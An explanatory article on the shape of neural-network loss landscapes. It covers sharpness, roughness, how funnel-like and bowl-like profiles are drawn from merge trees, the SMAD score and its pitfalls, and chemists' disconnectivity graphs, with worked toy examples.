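# Funnel-like and bowl-like loss landscapes in neural networks, and what their shape says about training and generalisation

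## Loss, minima and the two questions asked of a landscape's shape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples, the training data. A loss function measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss, which is near zero when the outputs match and grows as they get worse. If each possible setting of the weights is a location on a map, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground there, the heights form a surface called the loss landscape. Training is an attempt to walk downhill on it. Researchers describe its low regions as funnels, as bowls, or as flat but rough ground, and they try to infer from the shape how hard a network is to train and how well it will do on examples outside the training data.

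Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define the loss landscape as the graph of the average loss over the training data as a function of the weights, for a fixed architecture (the number and arrangement of the network's units), training set and loss function. Changing the training data therefore changes the surface, even for the same network. Data outside the training set do not affect the surface, which matters when people use its shape to predict performance on new data.

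### A landscape with two weights

Real networks have from thousands to many billions of weights, too many to draw the loss as a surface, but two weights are enough to show the main features. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight b and then multiplies the result by a weight a. If its only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, the network's output is ab, and a common choice of loss is half the squared error, ½(ab − 1)². Moon (2026) studies training on this surface in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*.

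The standard training method, gradient descent, computes the gradient at the current weights, which is the list of slopes of the loss in each weight, and moves every weight a little downhill. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far they move. Suppose training starts at a = 2, b = 1, where the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. The slope is (ab − 1)b = 1 in a and (ab − 1)a = 2 in b. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.9 and 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.135. A second step brings it to 0.046, and the weights eventually settle near a = 1.81, b = 0.55, whose product is 1. With a step size of 1, the first step from the same start leads to a = 1, b = −1, where the output is −1 and the loss has risen to 2.

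A global minimum is a point with no lower point anywhere on the surface, and a local minimum is one with no lower point nearby. On this surface every setting with ab = 1 is a global minimum, so the minima form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, use nearly the same surface as their first example and note that all its local minima are global. They also review proofs that larger networks, even very wide ones, can have local minima that are not global.

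The only other point where the gradient is zero is the origin, where a = b = 0 and the loss is 0.5. The origin is a saddle, a point with zero gradient that is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Moving from the origin to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the loss to 0.28, while moving to (0.5, −0.5) raises it to 0.78.

The saddle is also the pass between the two curves of minima. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a line where one of the weights is zero, and the loss there is 0.5. The straight path through the origin climbs no higher than that. The barrier between two minima is the smallest rise in loss that a path between them must cross, so here it is 0.5. A basin is a connected low-loss region around one or more minima. Below a loss of 0.5 there are two separate basins, and they join at 0.5.

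Nobody can check every path in a large network, so researchers look for one with low loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) uses an algorithm called AutoNEB to build such a path between two separately trained image classifiers. A path found this way gives only an upper limit on the barrier, since a lower route may exist.

Width and depth are different properties of a basin. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a wide basin as one where the loss rises slowly in most directions, and a deep basin as one whose minimum is much lower than its surroundings.

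### Sharpness and roughness

The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss surface curves near a point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in each principal direction. An eigenvalue is positive if the surface curves up in that direction, negative if it curves down, and zero if it does not curve. The eigenvalues are easy to work out for the two-weight surface.

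| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Curvatures | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 0 | minimum |
| (4, 0.25) | 0 | 16.06 and 0 | minimum |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 and 0 | minimum, in the other basin |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | saddle |

At each minimum, the curvature is zero along the curve, because the loss does not change in that direction. The other curvature is a² + b².

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises near a solution, usually measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and flatness is the opposite. By this measure (4, 0.25) is about eight times as sharp as (1, 1), although both settings multiply the input by exactly 1 and so produce the same output for every input. Gan (2026) points out in *Product-Stability* that sharpness has no upper limit along such a curve of equivalent settings.

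Sharpness limits the step size. Close to a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − (step size × λ). If that factor is below −1, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights move away from the minimum. This gives the classical rule that the step size must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness. The limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.12 at (4, 0.25). Moon's analysis has the same condition, so no minimum on this surface is stable when the step size exceeds 1. Cohen and colleagues found that large networks often train at this limit, with the sharpness rising to about 2 divided by the step size and then hovering there. Gan sets out to explain this finding.

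The largest eigenvalue describes only the steepest direction, and in a big network the loss can behave very differently in other directions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of language models with seven or eight billion parameters in random directions. Scores on standard tests stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction they could find, the scores collapsed at the smallest shift they tried. These scores were based on whether answers were right or wrong. When they used a measure based on the probabilities the model assigns, the surface was smooth and the edge of the basin disappeared.

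Roughness is a separate property: the amount of small-scale variation in the loss, such as many little minima and saddles, whatever the average slope. Suppose that along a line through one surface, the loss falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and climbs back to 1. Along a line through another, it stays between 0 and 0.1 but rises and falls by 0.1 fifty times. The total variation, which is the sum of all the rises and falls, is 2 for the first line and 10 for the second. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) bases its measure of roughness on total variation in order to describe a whole region, whereas a Hessian describes the surroundings of one minimum.

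The bumpy line in this example is flat from a distance, but its curvature may be high at the bottom of any one dip. Whether it counts as flat therefore depends on the scale. *LossLens* (2024), which presents a system for inspecting landscapes, warns that "smooth" and "rough" also depend on scale.

### Trainability and generalisation

People study the shape of a loss landscape to answer two questions. The first, trainability, is whether a practical optimiser, such as gradient descent, reaches low training loss in reasonable time. The second, generalisation, is how well the trained network performs on data it was not trained on. A network can do very well on one and fail completely on the other.

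The standard demonstration comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels no longer had any relation to the images, and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. Training on the random labels took only slightly longer.

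The random-label network is thus highly trainable but does not generalise at all. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the difference between the error rates on training data and new data the generalisation gap. The gap estimated from the test images is about 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones.

A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't prove that a network is good either. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) deliberately undertrained a classifier on the same photographs, making five passes over 5,000 images and heavily restricting what it could learn. It got 54.8% of the training images right and 48.9% of the test images. The gap is only about six points, but the network gets more than half of the test images wrong because it failed to learn the training images well.

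The random-label experiment is a large part of why researchers study the landscape to understand generalisation. Inception can fit any labels, so its good test performance cannot be explained in the classical way, by saying that the network is too limited to memorise its data. Many settings of its weights fit the true labels perfectly, and some of them must do badly on new images. Test performance therefore depends on which setting training reaches, and the shape of the surface might influence that or at least give a sign of it. Either possibility needs its own evidence. Sun and colleagues leave generalisation out of their survey and treat the landscape as a matter of optimisation, meaning how low the loss can get.

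### The whole surface and the ground around one point

"The landscape" can mean the whole surface, over every setting of the weights, or the neighbourhood of the single point where training stopped. The *Landscaper* study by Chen and colleagues calls the corresponding properties global structure and local structure. Barrier heights and the connections between basins are global, while curvature and sharpness are local.

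The two-weight surface shows the difference. Suppose training stops at (1, 1) and someone plots the loss at every point within a distance of 1. The plot contains a single trough. The saddle is 1.41 away and the second basin lies beyond it, so nothing in the plot shows that the basin exists. Most published pictures of real landscapes are made in a similar way. Researchers take one trained network, shift its weights along a few chosen directions and record the loss at each point.

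The word "funnel" has two meanings. For the whole loss surface, it means that many minima are arranged so that their losses decrease, across low barriers, towards one lowest region. For the neighbourhood of one trained network, it describes the shape of a landscape profile, a drawing in which a basin's width at each height is the number of sampled points with loss at or below that height. A funnel-like profile is narrow at the bottom and wide at the top because few sampled points have loss near the minimum, whereas a bowl-like profile is wide at the bottom because many do.

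The contrast between funnels and bowls comes from the profiles in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (Geniesse, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which show the loss landscapes of networks trained to solve a simple physics equation. Networks with lower error had smoother, more funnel-like landscapes, while those with higher error had flatter but rougher, more bowl-like ones.

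In the results of Geniesse and colleagues, the networks that failed to solve the equation have the wide-bottomed profile, where the weights can shift a fair way while barely raising the loss. This is the opposite of what the association between flat minima and better generalisation would suggest. Gan traces that association back to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, and a training method called SAM now improves generalisation by deliberately seeking low sharpness.

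## How the shape of a basin is measured and drawn

Any picture of a large network's loss surface shows only a sample of it. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, review the ways researchers take that sample. Most researchers cut a line or a plane through the surface and plot the loss along it. Merge trees, which record how the basins in a sample connect, are not widely used in machine learning, although Geniesse and colleagues used them to produce their funnel-like and bowl-like profiles.

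To draw a profile, the researcher chooses and scales directions in which to shift the trained weights, and computes the loss on a grid. Software then identifies which grid points belong to the same basin and draws the result. The choices at each step can change the drawn shape even if the network stays the same.

### Choosing the directions

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that sets how far each weight moves relative to the others. If θ stands for the trained weights and δ for a direction, the shifted networks have weights θ + αδ, where α is the size of the shift. Plotting the loss against α gives a curve, and plotting it against the sizes of shifts along two directions gives a surface.

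In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plot the loss along random directions, drawing each component from a normal distribution. In a large network, two such directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so they don't need to be adjusted to make them so. By the formula the paper quotes, the cosine of the angle between them is typically below 0.001 for a network with 855,770 weights.

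A random direction contains a little of every principal direction, so the curvature along it is a weighted average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones, the average is positive and hides the negative curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, measured how often this happens. Their test function has a saddle where 1,000 directions curve up and somewhat fewer curve down, all equally strongly. Of 10,000 random planes through it, only about 0.5% showed a saddle.

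Random planes also hid saddles in real networks. Böttcher and Wheeler trained ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Training stopped at a saddle, where the largest curvature was about 5,008 and the most negative about −16, but in random planes the point looked like the bottom of a bowl. The same was true of DenseNet-121, a classifier with almost seven million weights, whose largest and most negative curvatures were 1,938 and −109. Moving DenseNet-121 along its downward direction reduced the training loss by a factor of more than ten, but the resulting network had a large loss on the test images, so it was not a better classifier.

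Li and colleagues warned that a random slice that looks like a bowl only shows that upward curvature outweighs downward curvature on average, although a slice that curves down somewhere does show that the full surface does too. They checked their own plots by comparing the most negative eigenvalue with the largest one at each point. For their DenseNet, the ratio was under 1% in size over a large region, and they concluded that the plots had left out nothing major. In Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet-121, the ratio is about 6%, and that was enough to hide a much lower loss. A small ratio is therefore weak evidence that a slice hides nothing.

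The alternative is to use the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are the principal directions. For ResNet-56 the full Hessian would have more than 700 billion entries, so the software computes only the product of the Hessian and a direction, which it can get by differentiating the loss twice. Repeatedly multiplying a direction by the Hessian turns it towards the principal direction with the strongest curvature. On the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)², all four entries of the Hessian at (1, 1) are 1. Multiplying by this Hessian turns the direction (1, 0) into (1, 1), and (1, 1) into (2, 2). The direction of strongest curvature is therefore (1, 1), and its curvature is 2.

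Geniesse and colleagues plot the loss along the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, because the loss changes most along them. This leaves out directions where the loss curves gently, and those where it curves downward, unless that downward curvature is large. Böttcher and Wheeler instead pair the direction of largest curvature with the direction of most negative curvature, and their planes show the saddles. Two plots along Hessian eigenvectors can therefore look quite different at the same point.

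Neither kind of direction is designed to show the path that training took. Li and colleagues found that random planes captured almost none of the movement, so they plotted the path along the two directions in which the weights had moved most. These two directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation along the path.

### Scaling the directions

The same shift in weights can change the loss by different amounts in different networks. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) compute the same output, but adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss to 0.005 at (1, 1) and to 0.08 at (4, 0.25), sixteen times as much. Plots of the two would make the second look much more fragile. If both weights grow by 10% instead, the output is 1.21 in each case, so the loss is the same.

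In many large networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change the output. Dinh and colleagues used this fact to build equivalent networks with different apparent sharpness. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, makes the size of the weights matter even less.

Li and colleagues showed that the apparent width of a basin can be misleading. They trained a nine-layer image classifier with batch sizes of 128 and 8,192 images per step, then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution looked sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch solution looked sharper instead. The small-batch network did better on new images in both cases. The solution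 with smaller weights looked sharper each time because a shift of a fixed size changed its weights by a larger proportion.

"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" introduced filter normalisation to correct for differences in the scale of the weights. A filter is a group of weights that together detect one feature. In a fully connected layer, it consists of the weights leading into one unit. The method draws a random direction and rescales the part belonging to each filter to the same length as the filter itself, replacing d by d × ‖θ‖ / ‖d‖, where θ is the filter's weights, d is the matching part of the direction, and ‖ ‖ is the length. A shift of 0.1 then moves each filter by a tenth of its own length. In plots made this way, the large-batch solution was still sharper than the small-batch one, but by much less than in the plots without normalisation, and sharpness now correlated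 with higher test error. Rescaling whole layers at once worked less well, and in one case the flatter-looking network had the higher test error.

Hessian eigenvectors usually have length 1, whatever the size of the weights. Böttcher and Wheeler do not rescale them. This works for finding saddles at one point, but it does not solve the scaling problem when comparing the widths of basins in different networks.

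### Filling the grid

Geniesse and colleagues place 41 evenly spaced positions along each direction, with the trained network in the middle. Each grid point is a network with slightly different weights, and the software has to run it on the data to find its loss. Three directions need 41³ = 68,921 evaluations, four need about 2.8 million, and five would need about 116 million.

Chen and colleagues' *Landscaper* study comes with a software package that automates the procedure. According to vis4sciml's *Using Landscaper*, the user writes a function that computes the loss over the whole dataset, and the package calls it for every grid point. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, Chen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to find three eigenvectors, 73 seconds for a two-dimensional landscape and 927 seconds for a three-dimensional one. They typically use between two and five directions, because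 the computation needed for a dense grid grows exponentially with the number of directions.

Networks with batch normalisation also need a correction. They rescale their outputs with averages stored during training, and these averages are wrong for the shifted weights. The *LossLens* software updates them at each grid point before it measures the loss. Otherwise, the plot would contain numerical errors unrelated to the landscape.

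The grid lists only points and their losses, so finding basins also requires a rule for which points are neighbours. Geniesse and colleagues link each point to its 4n nearest neighbours, where n is the number of directions, and keep a link only if each point is among the other's nearest neighbours. In two dimensions this gives the eight points surrounding each interior point. In three dimensions it gives only 12 of the 26 surrounding points. Six of these lie along the axes, and the other six are chosen arbitrarily from 12 diagonal points that are all equally far away.

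Missing links between grid points can create false minima. Suppose a smooth, straight valley runs from corner to corner of a three-dimensional grid, and its walls curve up a hundred times as strongly as its floor. From a grid point on the floor, the next one down the valley lies diagonally across a grid cube, so it is not among the 12 nearest points that the software links to. All the linked neighbours are partway up a wall and have a higher loss, so the software counts the point as a minimum. With 41 positions per direction, the valley has one real minimum, but the software also counts at least 32 false ones. Hessian directions make this less likely close to the trained network, because the valleys there line up with the axes of the grid, but the valleys may bend farther out.

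Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models*, tested how many neighbours they needed for points scattered at random in five dimensions. They started with many candidate neighbours for each point and pruned the unnecessary links. The number of useful links levelled off only at about 500 candidates per point, whereas the 4n rule would give 20. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a regular grid needs fewer links than scattered points, but the gap is a reason to check whether a result holds when the number of neighbours changes.

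### Merge trees and persistence

A merge tree records which basins exist at each level of loss and when they join. A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose a sample has 11 points in a row, each linked to the ones beside it, with these losses:

10, 5, 2, 7, 3, 0, 4, 1, 6, 8, 9

Basins can be tracked by raising a loss threshold from 0 and keeping only the points at or below it. A new basin appears whenever the threshold reaches a point that is lower than its neighbours. Two basins join when it reaches the lowest point on the ridge between them.

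| Threshold | What happens | Points in each basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basin A appears | A: 1 |
| 1 | Basin B appears | A: 1, B: 1 |
| 2 | Basin C appears | A: 1, B: 1, C: 1 |
| 4 | A and B join | A and B: 4, C: 1 |
| 7 | C joins them | all three: 8 |
| 10 | The threshold reaches the highest point | the whole row: 11 |

The tree has three tips, one for each minimum, and two forks, at losses of 4 and 7. If the sample covers more directions, the forks are saddles.

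Persistence measures how prominent a minimum is. When two basins join, the one with the lower minimum continues and the other ends. The persistence of the basin that ends is the height of the fork minus the height of that basin's minimum. B begins at 1 and ends at 4, so its persistence is 3. C begins at 2 and ends at 7, so its persistence is 5. A never joins a deeper basin, so its persistence is usually set to the full range of the sample, which is 10.

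Researchers plot the starting and ending loss of each basin in two ways. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (Xie, Geniesse and colleagues, 2024) uses a persistence diagram, which plots each basin as a dot, with its starting loss against its ending loss, so shallow basins lie close to the diagonal. Chen and colleagues also use a persistence barcode, where each basin is a bar running from its starting loss to its ending loss. They treat many short bars as noise and a long bar as a deep basin that could trap the optimiser.

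Persistence helps when ordinary plots hide small features. Xie and colleagues plotted the landscape of ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-56, after removing its skip connections, which let signals bypass layers. A few very high losses stretched the vertical scale and made the rest of the surface look simple. The plot showed the detail only after they cut off the extreme values, but the merge tree of the same sample had many branches without this adjustment.

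### Drawing the landscape profile

Geniesse and colleagues turn the merge tree into a profile by adapting a method that Oesterling and colleagues used to draw clusters of data as hills. Each minimum becomes a valley whose width represents the number of points in its basin. When two basins join, their valleys merge into one whose width represents the combined total.

For the row of 11 points, the profile has three narrow valleys, with bottoms at losses of 0, 1 and 2. Valley A is one point wide until the loss reaches 3, where it widens to two points. At a loss of 4 it merges with B into a valley four points wide. At 7 this valley merges with C and becomes eight points wide, and at the top it is 11 points wide. Geniesse and colleagues also colour each valley by the average loss of its points and mark the minima and saddles with dots.

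The drawing shows how many points there are at each level but not where they are, so a long, thin trough and a round hollow have the same outline if they have the same number of points at every level. The left-to-right order of the valleys is also unrelated to distance.

### Why a perfect bowl can look like a funnel

The width is a count of points, so it depends on how many directions the sample has. For example, in a smooth quadratic bowl that is equally curved in all n directions, the loss is proportional to the square of the distance from the minimum, so the points with a loss below h fill a ball whose radius is proportional to √h. The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the number of points below h is proportional to h^(n/2).

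This holds as long as the ball stays inside the grid. If the top of the profile is the height at which the ball first touches the edge, the share of the points below half that height is (½)^(n/2).

| Directions | Points below loss h grow as | Share below half height | Outline of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h^(1/2) | 71% | parabola |
| 2 | h | 50% | V with straight sides |
| 3 | h^(3/2) | 35% | narrow spout that flares outwards |
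| 4 | h² | 25% | narrower spout, wider flare |

In one dimension the profile has the same shape as the bowl. In three dimensions the same kind of bowl has a funnel-like profile, even though it is smooth and has one minimum and no barriers.

In three dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a cubic grid contains only 52% of the points, and the corners contain the rest. One measure of the bottom that includes the corners is the share of all grid points whose loss is in the lowest tenth of the range. For a bowl that curves equally in every direction, this share falls from 32% in one dimension to 9% in three and 5% in four.

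If the bowl instead has curvatures of 100, 1 and 1, and the grid runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, the loss rises to 50 along the first direction but only to 0.5 along the other two. Almost all of the variation comes from the first direction, so the number of grid points with loss below h grows roughly as √h, as it would in one dimension. About 31% of the points are in the lowest tenth of the range, and the profile is close to a parabola, with a wide bottom. This bowl is as smooth as the previous one and also has a single minimum.

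Changing the plotting range can have the same effect. If the grid covers only −0.1 to 0.1 along the steep direction, the loss rises by 0.5 along each of the three directions, and the share in the lowest tenth returns to 9%. The profile changes from bowl-like to funnel-like even though the surface is the same. Chen and colleagues' software offers this kind of scaling as an option, with a range proportional to 1/√λ for a direction of curvature λ, but they used the same range in every direction in their own experiments.

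In a related way of drawing high-dimensional functions, Liu and colleagues adjust for the counting effect by taking the nth root of the number of points, where n is the number of dimensions, so that the drawn size better reflects the volume. For the equally curved bowl, this turns h^(n/2) into h^(1/2), so the outline is a parabola for any number of directions. Geniesse and colleagues use the plain count in their profiles.

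A valley's outline can change from funnel-like to bowl-like because the relative sizes of the curvatures or the plotting range changed, even if the roughness did not. The separate valleys in a profile, which mark minima, are a better guide to roughness than the outline of one valley, though some of those minima may be artefacts of the grid.

The calculation also helps to explain a comparison by Geniesse and colleagues, who drew profiles of the same physics-informed networks with three directions and then with four. The overall shapes were similar, but the four-direction profiles had many more minima and saddles and were much spikier. The extra critical points are a property of the sample, but some of the spikiness comes from counting points in a space with one more dimension.

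### SMAD, a score for smoothness

Chen and colleagues propose a single number to summarise a merge tree, the saddle-minimum average distance, or SMAD. Their formula is

SMAD = (1/m) × Σ (pᵢ/R) × (wᵢ/N)

The sum runs over the m minima that connect to a saddle. For each minimum, pᵢ is the height from the minimum up to the saddle where its branch first joins another, and the weight wᵢ is the number of points from which walking downhill leads to that minimum. R is the range of losses in the sample, and N is the number of points in it. SMAD is the average, over the m minima, of relative depth times relative size. Chen and colleagues interpret a low score as a smooth landscape of shallow, connected basins, and a high score as one with sharp or separate basins.

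In the row of 11 points, A is 4 below its first fork, B is 3 below and C is 5 below. Three points drain into A, four into B and four into C. With R = 10 and N = 11, the score is (0.4 × 3/11 + 0.3 × 4/11 + 0.5 × 4/11) / 3, or about 0.13.

Because the score is an average over basins, it can fall when a surface gets rougher. A surface with two equal basins, each with a relative depth of 0.5 and half of the points, has two terms of 0.25 and so scores 0.25. Adding 98 tiny dimples to the upper slopes, above the pass between the basins, makes the surface rougher. The sum stays at about 0.5 because the dimples contribute almost nothing, but the formula now divides it by 100 instead of 2. The score falls to about 0.005, which is meant to indicate a much smoother landscape. Dimples lower down would reduce it further, because the large basins would then join a dimple's branch before they reached the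 pass.

No relative depth is more than 1, and the relative sizes add up to at most 1, so the formula cannot give a sample with m minima a score above 1/m. A landscape with a hundred minima scores at most 0.01, however high its barriers. Chen and colleagues report 0.294 for an image classifier that they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 pictures and 0.130 for a well-trained one, and they take the higher score as a sign of roughness. If the software follows the printed formula, the overtrained network's sample had at most three minima with a saddle, while the well-trained network's could have had up to seven. The higher score is therefore better evidence of a few deep basins than of a bumpy surface.

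The formula also has no value for a surface with one minimum. Such a surface has no saddle, so the sum is empty, m is zero, and the software must follow some convention. If it paired the minimum with the highest point of the sample, a perfect bowl would score 1, the worst possible score.

Averages have caused a similar problem in real measurements. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-20 four times with skip connections and four times without. Without skip connections, the merge tree had more saddles but lower average persistence, so the average alone would have made the more complicated landscape look smoother. The average was not misleading in their experiments with physics-informed networks, where it rose with the number of saddles.

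SMAD gave the intended order when Chen and colleagues tested it on ResNet-20 with and without skip connections. The mean score was about 40 times as high without them (0.0057 against 0.00015), but the spread between the runs without them was 0.0098, larger than the mean, so a few runs may account for most of the difference. Chen and colleagues recommend reading SMAD together with other measures. The most useful would be the number of minima and the full list of persistences, since they would show whether a low score comes from shallow basins or just from a large number of them.

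### Barriers that disappear when the sample has more directions

Basins that look separate in a slice may be connected outside it. On the two-weight surface, for example, the settings (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both have zero loss. The loss rises to 6.2 at the midpoint of the straight line between them, so a plot along that line shows two minima separated by a high barrier. In the full plane, both points lie on the curve ab = 1, and the loss stays at zero along the curve between them.

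Chen and colleagues found the same effect in networks that predict which product a catalysed chemical reaction will favour. For a network whose largest Hessian eigenvalues were of similar size, sampling along three directions showed separate basins, but sampling along five showed that they belonged to one connected valley. For another network, whose largest eigenvalue was far above the rest, the extra directions changed almost nothing.

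Adding directions can lower the measured barrier between two basins but cannot raise it, as long as the new sample contains all the old points and links, because every old path is still available. Basins that look separate in the five-dimensional sample might therefore join in a sixth direction. This makes evidence that two basins are connected stronger than evidence that they are separate, although a coarse grid can miss a narrow ridge between its points and make the barrier look lower than it is.

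For a fixed number of evaluations, sampling more directions makes the grid coarser. A grid with 41 positions in each of three directions takes 68,921 evaluations. With the same number, a grid in five directions can have at most nine positions in each, so its points are five times as far apart over the same range.

Even 41 positions may be too few for a rough surface. If the loss along a line rises and falls smoothly fifty times at even intervals, the 41 sample points are one and a quarter waves apart, and the plot shows only about ten slow waves. The missing waves can be detected only by repeating the measurement on a finer grid, and halving the spacing in three dimensions takes about eight times as many loss evaluations.

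Each of these samples also surrounds a single trained network. Geniesse and colleagues suggest building samples from several separately trained networks, and expect the resulting profiles to show more distinct basins.

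## Funnels: how many minima are arranged

Sampling the loss around one trained network cannot show how its minimum relates to minima elsewhere on the surface. Chemists studied how minima are arranged before machine-learning researchers did, because a molecule's energy also forms a surface with a huge number of minima. Each point on that surface is an arrangement of the atoms, and each minimum is a stable arrangement.

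### Protein folding and the definition of a funnel

A protein is a chain of small molecules that has to fold into a particular shape to work. If the chain has 100 links and each link can take three positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion per second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins fold quickly. Miller, Doye and Wales (1998), in *Structural relaxation in Morse clusters*, credit Levinthal with pointing out this puzzle and explain how a funnel solves it. If most downhill routes on the energy surface converge on the working shape, the protein only has to keep losing energy to reach it, and it never visits most of the other shapes.

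Doye, Miller and Wales (1998), in *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, define a funnel as all the minima from which a monotonic sequence leads to the same lowest minimum. A monotonic sequence is a series of neighbouring minima in which each one is lower than the one before.

The definition leaves out the height of the barriers between the minima, which also affects how easy the lowest one is to reach. Miller and colleagues contrast staircase landscapes, where the drops between minima are large compared with the barriers, with sawtooth landscapes, where the drops are comparatively small. Their example of a staircase is a small cluster of potassium chloride, which reaches its crystal structure even when it cools rapidly. A single-funnel loss landscape needs both downward steps and low barriers.

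The Rastrigin function, a standard test for search methods, shows why both features matter. *A Local Optima Network View of Real Function Fitness Landscapes* (Tomassini, 2022) uses it in several dimensions. In one dimension it is x² + 10 − 10 cos(2πx), a parabola with a wave added. Between −30 and 30 it has 61 minima, one close to each whole number, which form a single funnel because they get steadily lower towards the lowest one at zero. Near x = 30, moving to the next minimum inward means climbing only 0.2 to reach one 59 lower. Next to the bottom, it means climbing 19 to reach one only 1 lower. A method that only moves downhill in small steps gets stuck in whichever dip it starts in.

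### Disconnectivity graphs

Chemists draw the arrangement of minima as a disconnectivity graph. They first search the surface for minima and for transition states, which are saddles that curve down in exactly one direction. The lowest pass between two neighbouring minima is a transition state. The chemists then choose evenly spaced energy levels and, at each level, group together the minima that are connected by paths staying at or below that level. Each group is a node in the graph, and lines join it to the groups it splits into at the next level down. Each branch ends at the energy of one minimum. The graph is similar to a merge tree, except that the minima and saddles come from a search of the surface rather than from a grid around one point.

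The vertical axis is energy, and the horizontal positions have no meaning. In a single funnel, lowering the energy level separates minima from the main group a few at a time, so the graph has a tall stem with short branches. Doye and colleagues compare it to a palm tree. If there are two funnels, the stem splits into two large stems, each with its own branches.

According to Miller and colleagues, levels spaced too far apart hide the structure, while levels spaced too close together show every transition state separately and obscure the overall shape.

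### A cluster with two funnels

The standard example of a landscape with two funnels is the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster, a computer model of 38 atoms that attract each other at a distance and repel each other when very close. Energies are in units of the attraction between one pair of atoms. The lowest minimum, at −173.93, is a small piece of regular crystal. The second lowest, at −173.25, is an incomplete icosahedron, a shape with a different symmetry.

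Doye and colleagues collected 6,000 minima and 8,633 transition states with a search that favoured low energies. The landscape has many more minima, but the sample appears to cover the bottom well, because the last 3,000 minima they found displaced only 13 of the 200 lowest. In the graph, 446 minima belong to the icosahedral funnel and only 47 to the funnel that contains the lowest minimum.

A cluster that cools from a liquid-like state almost always enters the wider icosahedral funnel and gets stuck there. The easiest way out that the search found climbs to an energy of −169.71, which is 3.54 above the icosahedral minimum, and the minimum on the other side is only 0.68 lower than the icosahedral one. The route also passes through the liquid-like part of the landscape, which has an enormous number of possible states. General-purpose searches had so much trouble with this cluster that researchers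 first found its lowest minimum through physical insight.

### Why the arrangement matters more than the number

A landscape with many minima can be far easier to search than one with few. The time a physical system takes to cross a barrier grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.5. If a landscape has 1,000 minima in a row, each lower than the last by 1, with barriers of 0.1 between them, each crossing takes about 1.2 units of time, and the whole descent, including some backward jumps, takes about 1,400. If a landscape has only two minima, with a barrier of 10 between them, a system that starts in the wrong one takes about 485 million units to get out.

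Miller and colleagues studied a cluster of 13 atoms whose landscape they could adjust by changing the range of the attraction. With the longest range they tried, the landscape was a perfect funnel, in which every minimum was connected to the lowest one by at most two steps, each to a lower minimum. As they shortened the range, the number of minima rose sharply, but almost all of them still lay in the main funnel. Finding the lowest minimum became harder because the surface sloped less steeply, the barriers on the way down were higher, and some routes took five steps.

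### Disconnectivity graphs of neural networks

Verpoort, Lee and Wales (2020), in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, used these tools to ask why simple training methods do not get trapped in high-loss minima. They compared networks with different depths and amounts of training data. The study's archive, *Research data supporting "Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks"*, contains LJAT19, a data set they made for the study, and two data sets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository.

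The archive also contains input files for three programs that chemists use to explore molecules: GMIN, OPTIM and PATHSAMPLE. GMIN looks for minima by basin hopping. As Tomassini describes it, the program shifts the current solution at random, moves downhill to the nearest minimum, continues from either that minimum or the previous one, and repeats. OPTIM finds the transition states between minima. It can find one by climbing along a single Hessian eigenvector while moving downhill in every other direction. Moving downhill from the transition state on both sides then leads to the two minima it connects. PATHSAMPLE combines the results into a network of minima and connections, from which researchers can draw the disconnectivity graph.

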